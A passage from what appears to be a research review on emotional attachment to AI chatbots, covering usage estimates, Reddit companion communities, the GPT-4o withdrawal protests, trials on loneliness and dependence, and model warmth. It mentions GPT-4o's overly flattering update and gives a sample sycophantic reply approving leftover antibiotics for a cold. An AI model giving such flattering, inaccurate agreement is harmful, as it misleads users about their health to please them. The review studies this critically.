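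The figure also covers only one week. If the same people show these signs every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million. If entirely different people did so each week, the total would be 52 times as large, about 62 million, or nearly 8% of the user base. The actual total is somewhere between the two. Attachment tends to last, which suggests a total nearer the lower end, but users who sound attached during only one bad week would raise it.

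OpenAI's two percentages also give a rough estimate of how many flagged messages each flagged user sends. The share of messages flagged (0.03%) is a fifth of the share of users flagged (0.15%). If the average user sends 30 messages a week, and all the flagged messages come from flagged users, then each flagged user sends an average of about six flagged messages a week. Most of these users could be sending only one or two, while a few send dozens.

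### A few heavy users

Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a group of power users, defined as anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study. Classifiers consistently detected more emotional cues among the power users. The researchers concluded that a small number of users produce a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, while most of the people they sampled used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways.

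Heavy use alone doesn't explain emotional use of ChatGPT. According to the MIT Media Lab, which worked with OpenAI on the study, only a small group of heavy users had emotional exchanges in a large part of their conversations. This group was also significantly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The researchers surveyed 4,076 power users and ordinary users, and the two groups gave broadly similar answers, with power users only slightly more likely to see ChatGPT as a friend. The survey may have missed many of the most devoted voice users, though, because it included only people who chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

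By a rough estimate from the British figures, daily users make up about one in eight of the adults who use AI for company or support, but account for 80% of the occasions on which it is used this way. The estimate assumes that the 4% of adults who are daily users do so once a day, another 4% once a week, and the remaining 25% six times a year. For every 100 adults, that makes 1,460 occasions a year from daily users, 208 from weekly users and 150 from the rest. The six times a year is a guess, but doubling it only lowers the daily users' share to about 74%.

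People who use AI often in general are also more likely to use it for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from it. In the American poll by Rainie and Husser, 66% of daily chatbot users qualified as companion users, against 30% of those who used a chatbot a few times a year. Part of the reason is that someone who opens ChatGPT every day has more chances to mention a bad week.

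The ChatGPT histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* suggest the same thing less directly. Participants treated the chatbot as a companion in 14.2% of all turns, but the average participant's share was only 9.1% even at the end of the period. A gap like this would arise if the people who write most also treat ChatGPT as a companion in a larger share of their turns, because they contribute more of the turns in the overall figure.

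Averages are a poor guide to harm when the harm is concentrated in a small group of users. If a company changed its model and the most attached 0.15% of users became much worse off, the average would barely change. The MIT Media Lab similarly notes that effects on a small group may not be noticeable in platform-wide figures.

### Who holds the logs

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the conversation data, choose the categories, run the classifiers and decide what to publish. Both have an interest in finding that dependence is rare. Outsiders can't rerun the counts, and Newsday notes that chatbot conversations are harder to study than social media because they are private.

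Reasonable choices about which conversations to count can change the result considerably. In 2025, before looking for emotional conversations, Anthropic removed those about writing stories, blog posts and fictional dialogue because it considered them uses of Claude as a tool. That is reasonable for most of them, but some of the relationships that Lee and colleagues studied had grown out of creative writing and role-play, so the filter may have removed some relevant conversations. Anthropic also left out role-play with fewer than four messages from the user. However, it counted some conversations as counselling that came from people preparing clinical documents, which may have raised the estimate.

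Romantic and sexual role-play accounts for less than 0.1% of conversations with Claude, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage it and bans sexually explicit content. Claude is also only for adults.

Anthropic's two studies, ten months apart, found emotional use of 2.9% and 6%. These figures are not directly comparable because the company changed both the category and the way it sampled. OpenAI likewise warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. The warning is honest, but a lack of comparability would make it hard to hold the company accountable for any trend.

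Neither company has measured how many users become emotionally dependent over time. Anthropic did not analyze individual users in its 2025 study, and says this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. OpenAI followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months, but its 0.15% figure is an estimate for a single week.

The surveys give some reason to think attachment is more common than OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. In Elon University's poll, 24% of the companion users, or about 6% of American adults online, said they would miss AI a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. That is a much weaker condition than OpenAI's example of an exclusive attachment at the expense of other relationships, and the poll covers only Americans, while OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT users worldwide. Still, the poll's figure is about forty times larger, and some of the gap probably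 comes from people who are attached to ChatGPT but have never typed anything that would reveal it.

It would be unfair to dismiss the company figures as public relations, since OpenAI published the unflattering finding that its heaviest users showed more signs of dependence. The low shares in the logs are also compatible with the independent surveys after accounting for their different units. Phang and colleagues put the instructions for their classifiers online, so other researchers can apply the same categories to chat histories that users choose to share, although the people least willing to share theirs may be the ones who confide in a chatbot most.

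## How ordinary tasks turn into attachment

Shi and colleagues argue that most people who get emotional support from an AI assistant did not set out to find it. They compare the process to a friendship at work, in which two people share a project, one mentions something personal, the other responds kindly, and the relationship changes. Their June 2026 paper contains no new data and draws on other studies, a few of them their own. There is good evidence that support sometimes starts by accident, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

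### From a task to a habit

A woman might ask ChatGPT to write a text message apologising to her partner after a fight. To get a good message, she has to explain what happened, and in doing so she admits that she feels guilty. Shi and colleagues give the similar example of a patient who wants help preparing questions for a doctor and reveals how anxious she is. In both cases the task prompts the disclosure. Fixing a spreadsheet formula requires no such explanation, so it is presumably much less likely to start the process of attachment.

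It is also easy to confide in a chatbot. A friend may be asleep, or may be the person the user has just argued with, and telling someone else risks embarrassment or becoming a burden. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) found similar reasons in Reddit discussions, where people valued chatbots for being always available, anonymous and non-judgmental, and for not having to give anything in return.

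Along with the draft, ChatGPT might tell her that her guilt is understandable, suggest another way of seeing the fight, or ask what she wishes she had said. Huang and colleagues call the first response validation and the last reflective prompting. Both can comfort her without interrupting work on the message, and she may hardly notice that the subject has changed.

The reply probably matters most if it surprises her. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which people found AI replies better than they had expected and often rated them as more supportive than human replies. If she had assumed that a chatbot could offer only platitudes, she now expects more from it, and she may open ChatGPT for that reason alone the next time she is upset. Each time she returns, she learns more about ChatGPT but doesn't find out how her friends would have responded, though they might have helped more. Shi and colleagues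 describe this as path dependence, meaning that an early choice makes repeating it easier and switching harder.

The claim is hard to check against usage figures because only the first of these conversations happens by accident, and counts of emotional support don't show how that support began. Anthropic's 2.9% figure covers conversations that people started out of an emotional need, so it would probably miss the woman with the text message until she came back on purpose.

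The most direct evidence for the later steps is a month-long trial in which daily personal conversations shifted people's stated preferences from humans towards AI. But the researchers assigned the topics, so the trial can't show how often people drift into such conversations on their own.

### What Reddit users say about how it began

Much of the evidence about first encounters comes from one Reddit community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to classify the community's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members. Only 16.7% of the posts, about 250, mentioned how the relationship had started.

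| How the relationship began | Share of all posts | Share of posts that gave an origin |
|---|---|---|
| By accident, through productivity | 6.6% | 40% |
| By accident, through entertainment | 1.8% | 11% |
| By accident, through curiosity | 1.5% | 9% |
| By accident, all routes | 10.2% | 61% |
| On purpose | 6.5% | 39% |

Accidental starts outnumber deliberate ones by about three to two, which supports Shi and colleagues, but they include people who wanted entertainment or were just curious. Starts through productivity, the closest to the workplace comparison, were only about as common as deliberate ones, at roughly 100 posts each. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that companionship emerges "unintentionally through functional use rather than deliberate seeking", which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The labels are also rough. When the researchers repeated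 the classification with another model, GPT-5-nano, agreement between the two models' labels was only moderate.

Some of the stories follow the workplace pattern closely. One member spent several months working with a chatbot called Mac on creative projects, problem-solving and poetry before the relationship became romantic. Another opened a ChatGPT account out of curiosity, began adding emoji and saying please and thank you, moved on to terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. The second story includes no crisis or confession, so attachment can't develop only when a chatbot comforts someone after a disclosure.

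Members also have a reason to say their relationships began by accident. People who announce an AI partner often expect others to think them lonely or desperate, and many stress that they weren't looking for one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that this lets members present themselves as rational people who happened to find love. Many of these accounts are surely true, but someone who went looking for an AI partner might well not say so.

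Lee and colleagues studied the same community, which had more than 75,000 members by then. Besides their thirteen interviews, they analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments and 43 survey responses, left from 502 after they removed spam and low-quality answers. Seven of the interviewees' relationships grew out of tasks, which agrees with the earlier analysis but isn't independent confirmation, because both teams drew on much the same online communities. *Technically Love* (2026) covers a wider set of Reddit communities, but it too relies on people who chose to post about a romance with an AI.

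### What ChatGPT and Replika have in common

Manoli and colleagues found that some ChatGPT and Replika users used each product for the other's main purpose. The researchers attribute this overlap to qualities the two chatbots share. These include humanlike qualities, such as emotional resonance and personalised replies, and qualities that no human has, such as constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance.

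The participants also formed deep attachments while denying that chatbots have "real" human qualities such as sentience. It seems, then, that people can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person.

All this fits the middle of Shi and colleagues' account, since a user can get a warm reply from either product, but it is weaker evidence about the order of events. Manoli and colleagues accepted only heavy users with at least a month's experience of their chatbot, so most had already formed the habit when they joined the study. The father in Spain described moving from medical questions to confiding, which helps show the order, but his is a single case.

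### What self-selected samples cannot show

If a million people used ChatGPT for job applications, 500 of them ended up in a relationship with it, and all 500 joined a forum, a researcher who read the forum would correctly find that relationships often begin with job applications. But the researcher couldn't learn from the forum that only 1 in 2,000 of the applicants ended up in a relationship.

Another problem is that most people probably first open ChatGPT for a practical reason or out of curiosity, so most later relationships will follow a task, whether or not the task contributed to them. Researchers could test whether it did by comparing people who started with different kinds of task, or by following new users from their first conversation. The chat histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* come closer to this than the forum posts do. The share of turns in which participants treated ChatGPT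 as a companion rose over about a year, as Shi and colleagues' account would predict, but ChatGPT also changed during that year.

Forums also tend to miss people who vented to a chatbot only once, and people who left because the relationship went badly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit posters may not represent other AI users. Even on companion forums, many posts aren't about the poster's own relationship. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used language models to code 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Although the search terms favoured words about relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts concerned the user's own relationship with a bot. A third of those contained no emotional language, compared with 85% of the posts about bots in general.

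### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, researchers could study how users reacted to losing it, instead of relying on users' memories of how they had come to like it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives the fullest timeline. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, despite a dispute in April 2025 over an update that made it too flattering. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and, during the launch demonstration, asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

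Protests under the hashtag #keep4o brought GPT-4o back for paying customers a day later. But in late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. Subscribers who had paid to keep GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations where they were most likely to want it.

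On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who were already trying to replace it themselves. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, the company's service for connecting other software to its models. But according to Wu, OpenAI also removed the newer version of the model from the API four days after the retirement, leaving a fixed version from November 2024.

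OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That is about 800,000 people if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The figure also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

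By the week after the retirement, a petition to bring GPT-4o back had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). Signing takes a few seconds, and a signature doesn't show whether the person wanted the model for company or for writing advertisements. The posts are more informative because many give reasons.

### What the protesters said they had lost

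*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts published on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

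The two kinds of loss often appeared together. Of the 192 posts about depending on GPT-4o for work, 93 also expressed attachment. Many of these users seem to have treated it as both a tool and a companion. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' account, though it is usually impossible to tell from such posts whether the work use or the attachment came first.

About two thirds of the posts expressed neither kind of loss, and some of the anger was about having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but Lai found no clear difference in their use of the language of friendship or grief. The size of the protest is therefore a poor measure of attachment. The posts also came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

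Wu's collection is far larger, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, and runs from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement in February, even though users had already had six months to get used to GPT-5 and its successors. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% said that nothing else could adequately replace it. Of the posts that were clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about moving to an alternative.

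The February peak may partly reflect better organisation, because the hashtag had become a movement with petitions and campaigns. The percentages are also provisional, since Wu coded the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model they were about, and hasn't finished checking how reliable the coding is.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard of 54,861 posts from Reddit forums devoted to ChatGPT and Replika. For each product, they compared posts from the 30 days before and after a major update. The ChatGPT update was the arrival of GPT-5, and the Replika update was the sudden removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors.

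The share of negative posts rose from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT and from 13% to 38% for Replika. Some of the increase could be ordinary complaints about a worse product, but posts expressing sadness and anger over a loss also rose, and users of both products described the chatbot as "gone" or as having become "someone else". About 15% of the ChatGPT posts and 20% of the Replika posts that expressed an attachment-related loss also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope", though these terms are not diagnoses.

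One would expect a stronger reaction among Replika users because the product is sold for intimacy, but the two updates also differed. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's users lost a sexual feature without warning, and some took the loss as a romantic rejection. De Freitas also can't separate the effect of the apps from differences in who uses them, such as people with fewer friends offline, and suspects that both matter.

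### What a withdrawal shows that a usage count does not

Usage logs can show that someone opened ChatGPT every night for a year, but not whether they would have been just as happy with a different chatbot. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o but kept the rest of the service running, people who only wanted answers or an evening chat could carry on with GPT-5. For people attached to GPT-4o in particular, GPT-5 was not a substitute, and their distress revealed that attachment. Someone who wrote to GPT-4o twice a week could be more attached than someone who used it for hours every day.

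It is less clear what they missed. Many protesters called the newer models cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across several generations of GPT models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, people may have missed a familiar manner, or a history with one particular model, that an equally empathetic successor couldn't supply.

Some users worked hard to keep their companions. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose companion ran on GPT-4o, applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for access. Others saved logs of important conversations, or had the chatbot describe its own style so they could paste the description into a new model's instructions. Lee and colleagues' participants found platform changes more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public, and some people moved their companions to other companies' chatbots.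 Lai found that few of the protesters on X had done this, perhaps because people who can take a companion elsewhere have less reason to protest.

None of this shows how common attachment is, since many people who grieved will have done so privately. It also doesn't settle whether these bonds are attachment in the full psychological sense. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of twelve studies of robots and chatbots that found personally meaningful bonds but neither proven attachment nor a distinct addiction. The withdrawal of GPT-4o adds evidence about how people react to separation, which is one of the usual signs of attachment, but little about another sign, whether having the chatbot made people more confident in the rest of their lives.

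The amount of distress also depends on how the relationship ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users' reactions varied with how final the loss seemed and how human they took the companion to be. It also found that no platform had deliberately designed an ending for these relationships. The GPT-4o user who wrote to a companion called Hugh, wishing they could have said goodbye, might have suffered less, even if just as attached, had OpenAI given more than a few hours' warning.

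## What trials show about the effects on users

The protests over GPT-4o show that some people had become attached to it, but not whether using it made them lonelier or happier. To find that out, researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't have the chatbot or who use a different version of it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to chatbots or tasks at random, so the groups should be much alike at the start. A clear difference between them at the end is therefore probably an effect of the assignment.

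### The 28-day trial

Fang and colleagues ran one of the largest trials of a general-purpose assistant, a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They offered participants $100 to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking with three kinds of topic. Participants either typed to ordinary ChatGPT or spoke to one of two voice versions, one instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other to be formal and emotionally distant. The personal-topic groups got a daily prompt, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal groups got daily prompts such as planning an office party, and the open-ended groups could talk about anything. Some of the non-personal prompts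 were fairly personal, including one about whether to confront a noisy neighbour.

The researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, socialising from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. To measure dependence, they asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". Participants began moderately lonely, averaging 2.22, and scored near the bottom of the scale for dependence (1.45) and problematic use (1.20). The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so they would have missed any change in the first few days.

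Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare kinds of chatbot use with each other but not with using no chatbot. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

Many of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out or were excluded. The researchers excluded 644 for missing daily tasks and another 101 for using the chatbot too little, so the results describe people who kept up daily use while being paid to do so.

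### Voice, text and topic

The clearest effect of the random assignment was on how long people talked. The engaging-voice group averaged 6.16 minutes a day, the neutral-voice group 5.56 and the text group 4.35, although the researchers had to estimate the text times from the messages. People assigned open-ended topics also talked longer (6.02 minutes) than those assigned personal (5.12) or non-personal topics (4.92).

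Fang and colleagues then adjusted for these differences in time, and found small but statistically significant differences in three of the outcomes:

| Group | Compared with | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | Text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | Text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics | Open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

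These figures appear to be in points on the questionnaires' own scales. The loneliness score is an average of eight answers, so changing one answer by one step changes the score by 0.125. A difference of 0.04 is about a third of a step on a single question.

Adjusting for time is also a problem, because the assignment itself changed how long people talked. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for six minutes a day was keener than most of the text group, while someone who spoke to the engaging voice for six minutes a day was about average for that group. The adjustment compares people like these, and the text user may be more dependent for reasons unrelated to typing. It would also hide any harm the engaging voice did by keeping people talking. The extra minutes can therefore be attributed to the assignment fairly confidently, but the apparent advantages of voice cannot.

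Those advantages also shrank among people who used voice more. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than comparable text users and had more problematic use.

Text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations, even when the voice was engaging. Automatic classifiers found empathy in 47% of ChatGPT's messages in text, 43% in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral voice. People also revealed more about themselves when typing, which Fang and colleagues suggest may be because typing is more private, especially in public places.

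### Why the heavy-use results don't show cause

In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less. For each standard deviation of extra time, they scored about 0.10 higher on emotional dependence and 0.04 higher on problematic use. When Phang and colleagues sorted the same participants into tenths by total time, socialising fell significantly among the heaviest users, while their dependence and problematic use rose significantly.

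But the researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day, and the heavy users chose to use it for twenty, so heavy use wasn't randomly assigned. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week. She sees fewer people, feels lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes every evening. In the data, she looks like someone ChatGPT has made lonely. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that wouldn't account for a breakup that came later.

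Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to long conversations and others to short ones, or take the chatbot away from some of its regular users.

The trial also can't show much about people like Ayrin, who spent more than 20 hours a week with Leo. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, or under 3.3 hours a week.

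### A shift in whom people would talk to

At the start and end of the month, participants also said whom they would choose for seven kinds of conversation, including venting or talking about personal issues. In the personal-topic group, the preference for humans fell by 10.3 percentage points and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 points (Shi and colleagues, June 2026). The paper doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points, but the underlying shares in a later analysis, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), show that they are percentage points.

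| Topics | Chose AI, start → end | Change (points) | Chose a human, start → end | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

In relative terms, the share of the personal-topic group choosing AI rose by 37% and the share choosing a human fell by 12%. People could choose more than one answer, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Even after a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, far more people chose a human than chose AI.

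The open-ended group was the closest to ordinary use. Only about 10% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal-topic group, yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. Its preference for humans fell, but not significantly more than in the non-personal group.

The groups' preferences also differed before the month began, when 31.6% of the personal-topic group chose AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between groups of roughly 330 people, so perhaps different kinds of people dropped out of each. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting preference, the odds of choosing AI at the end were still about three times as high in the personal-topic group.

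Overall, this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations with an assistant make people more willing to have such conversations again. It is weaker evidence that they turn away from other people, because the researchers recorded only whom participants said they would prefer to talk to, which may differ from whom they actually talk to.

### Choosing an AI and being assigned one

Most people who confide in ChatGPT have chosen to, and it may suit them better than it would suit others. Shi and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then assigned them largely at random to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, whatever their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus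 4.6 in the second.

Among people who had asked for the AI, those who got it rated their satisfaction with the conversation 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who got a human. They also felt more empathy from their partner. Among people who had asked for a human, those who got the AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who got a human, but they did not report significantly more empathy or enjoyment. The AI's messages were about equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. Studies of willing users alone will therefore tend to exaggerate what AI support would do for everyone else.

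The conversation also affected people's later preferences. When offered an AI or a human stranger for their next emotional experience, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared regardless of which partner they had originally wanted. People who talked to a human also found humans less judgmental than they had expected, so talking to a person can shift preferences too.

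The human side of the comparison was rather weak, though. The listeners were strangers who wrote about 15 words at a time, while the AI wrote 57. A close friend, who knows the person and can follow up a week later, might have done much better.

### Microsoft's five-week study

In the summer of 2024, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues asked 89 people to use an AI assistant for emotional and social purposes for at least ten minutes a day, either by discussing things like stress, health worries or their relationships, or by trying to befriend it (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*). Each participant used ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini or Pi, a chatbot with a more personal style. Another 60 people carried on using the internet and AI as usual. The researchers balanced the two groups on gender,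 mental health conditions and previous AI use, and gave preference to lonelier people when recruiting.

Scores for attachment to the AI rose by 61% in the active group and 28% in the other. The headline result is the difference, 33 percentage points, which doesn't mean that an extra third of the active group became attached. Small changes on a five-point scale can produce large percentages, since moving from 1 to 2 is a rise of 100%. The margin of error is also very wide, from 2 to 64 points. A more informative result is that 36 of the 89 active users agreed at the end that they felt attached to their chatbot. One wrote of ChatGPT, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night."

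Dependence, however, rose no more in the active group than in the other. At the end, about 15% of each group (13 of 89 active users and 9 of 60 others) had at least one of five symptoms, such as withdrawal or loss of control. This fits the view that attachment and dependence are different, but the study was too small and short to rule out a modest increase in dependence.

By the end, the active users also scored slightly higher than before on a scale of how much they liked spending time with other people. Chandra and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI can improve human relationships, and some participants described using its advice to avoid conflict. But the change did not differ significantly from the change in the comparison group, so the chatbots may not have caused it.

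About a third of the active users said they used AI as a primary source of mental health support, compared with 8% of the others. The difference is large, but the researchers had asked the active users to use AI for such things every day.

### Comfort and relief

Some of the Microsoft participants said an assistant had helped because it was available. One talked to ChatGPT while crying after a bad fight with a partner, and wrote that without it "I think I would have spiraled a bit". Another valued not having to make an appointment or feel embarrassed. By the end of the trial, active users had become more comfortable than the comparison group with discussing personal struggles, stress, awkward social situations and health worries with an AI, but not with seeking companionship from it.

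Five of the active users agreed that AI had made their mental health problems worse. One had talked to Gemini about depression and got generic advice, then repeated referrals to a suicide hotline they had said they didn't need.

For someone like the housebound woman with no other company, the relevant comparison is between talking to a chatbot and talking to nobody. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) comes close to this comparison. Some participants had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on assigned topics, while others wrote about the same topics in a journal. Talking to the chatbot made people feel happier at that moment, which is a real benefit, but the effect may not last until the next morning.

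There is some evidence that AI designed for mental health has longer-lasting benefits. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week randomised trial with students, the treatment group reported more positive feelings than the control group by the fourth week, and the gap reached a third of a standard deviation by the sixth. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster in the treatment group. General-purpose assistants might not have the same effect.

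### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants in the early summer of 2026. They randomly assigned each person to stop for either two weeks or a single day. The one-day group served as the comparison because its members could use AI as usual the rest of the time. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages.

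Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small effect, enough to make the average person in that group less lonely than roughly 54% of the comparison group instead of 50%. The two-week group also saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

Emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier studies of similar length also found little change in well-being. These include an experiment on sycophancy and one by Kirk and colleagues that varied how strongly a model's responses encouraged a relationship with the user.

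Most of these people were not confiding in ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that practical use replaces small exchanges with other people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. Some participants described going back to asking people, but this appeared in only 7.7% of the written answers. In 42.3%, participants reported little or no change in their social lives.

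In the trial, the time people had spent with ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they stopped using it. This counts against the simplest causal reading of the heavy-use results, that hours spent with ChatGPT make people lonely, because the heaviest users should then have gained most from stopping. However, participants estimated their own daily time and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. People who had held an account for longer benefited more from stopping, perhaps because ChatGPT had become a bigger part of their routines.

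The study has several limitations. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, compared with less than $6 for the others. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the others, so the people who remained in each group may not have been fully comparable. The study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone deeply attached to ChatGPT would presumably have refused, and might have found the two weeks much harder.

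### Results from companion products

The 28-day trial, Microsoft's study and the two weeks without AI all concern general-purpose assistants, of which Pi is the closest to a companion product. Much of the other evidence on loneliness comes from companion products. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which AI companions relieved loneliness in the moment by making users feel heard, and other research in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaced human contact and made loneliness worse. Both can be true, since use that comforts people in the short term may weaken their friendships over months.

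A longer follow-up would help to show whether this happens. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study covered a much longer period than any of the trials, but it didn't assign people to use Character.AI, and those who are losing touch with their friends may be the ones who keep using it. Nearly two thirds of the original group also didn't return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they had no follow-up data on how those users were doing.

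## Warmth and what tuning for it changes

Most of the trials described so far varied what people talked about or whether they used an assistant. Companies have more direct control over how an assistant replies, and researchers have begun to test the effects of changing the warmth of its replies.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, by signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. The definition comes from research on how people judge each other. It depends on the user's impression, so a reply can be warm whether or not the system feels anything.

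Empathy is narrower than warmth and means recognising what someone feels and responding to it. A cheerful greeting can be warm without being empathetic. People don't separate the two very sharply, though. The 2026 paper *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* describes an experiment that varied a chatbot's warmth and competence separately. The warmest version scored 2.8 points higher for warmth than the least warm version, and 1.7 points higher for emotional empathy. People also rated the more competent versions as warmer, so some of what users experience as warmth may just be good help.

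Politeness means avoiding offence, so a rejection letter can be polite but cold. Humanlike self-description is when a chatbot presents itself as having feelings or a life of its own. Sycophancy is agreement, flattery or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant.

Suppose someone writes: "I'm exhausted. This cold won't go away and I've got a huge week at work, so I'm taking some antibiotics left over from last year. That should clear it up, right?"

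| Style | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. See a doctor if it lasts more than ten days. |
| Warm | That sounds miserable, especially with such a big week ahead. I'm afraid the antibiotics won't help, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work on them. If it lasts more than ten days, please see a doctor. Could anything at work wait until you've slept? |
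| Sycophantic | Yes, smart plan. You know your body best, and starting now should have you fit for the week. |

The warm reply contains the same medical information as the neutral one. The sycophantic reply leaves that information out and hardly mentions how the person feels. A chatbot could also agree coldly ("Yes, that should work"), which would be just as wrong. If the warm reply began "I remember how awful my last cold was", it would add a false humanlike self-description.

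### Two ways to make a model warmer

One method is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples and permanently changes its internal numbers. Researchers take real conversations, have a language model rewrite each reply in a warmer style, and train the assistant to produce the rewritten replies.

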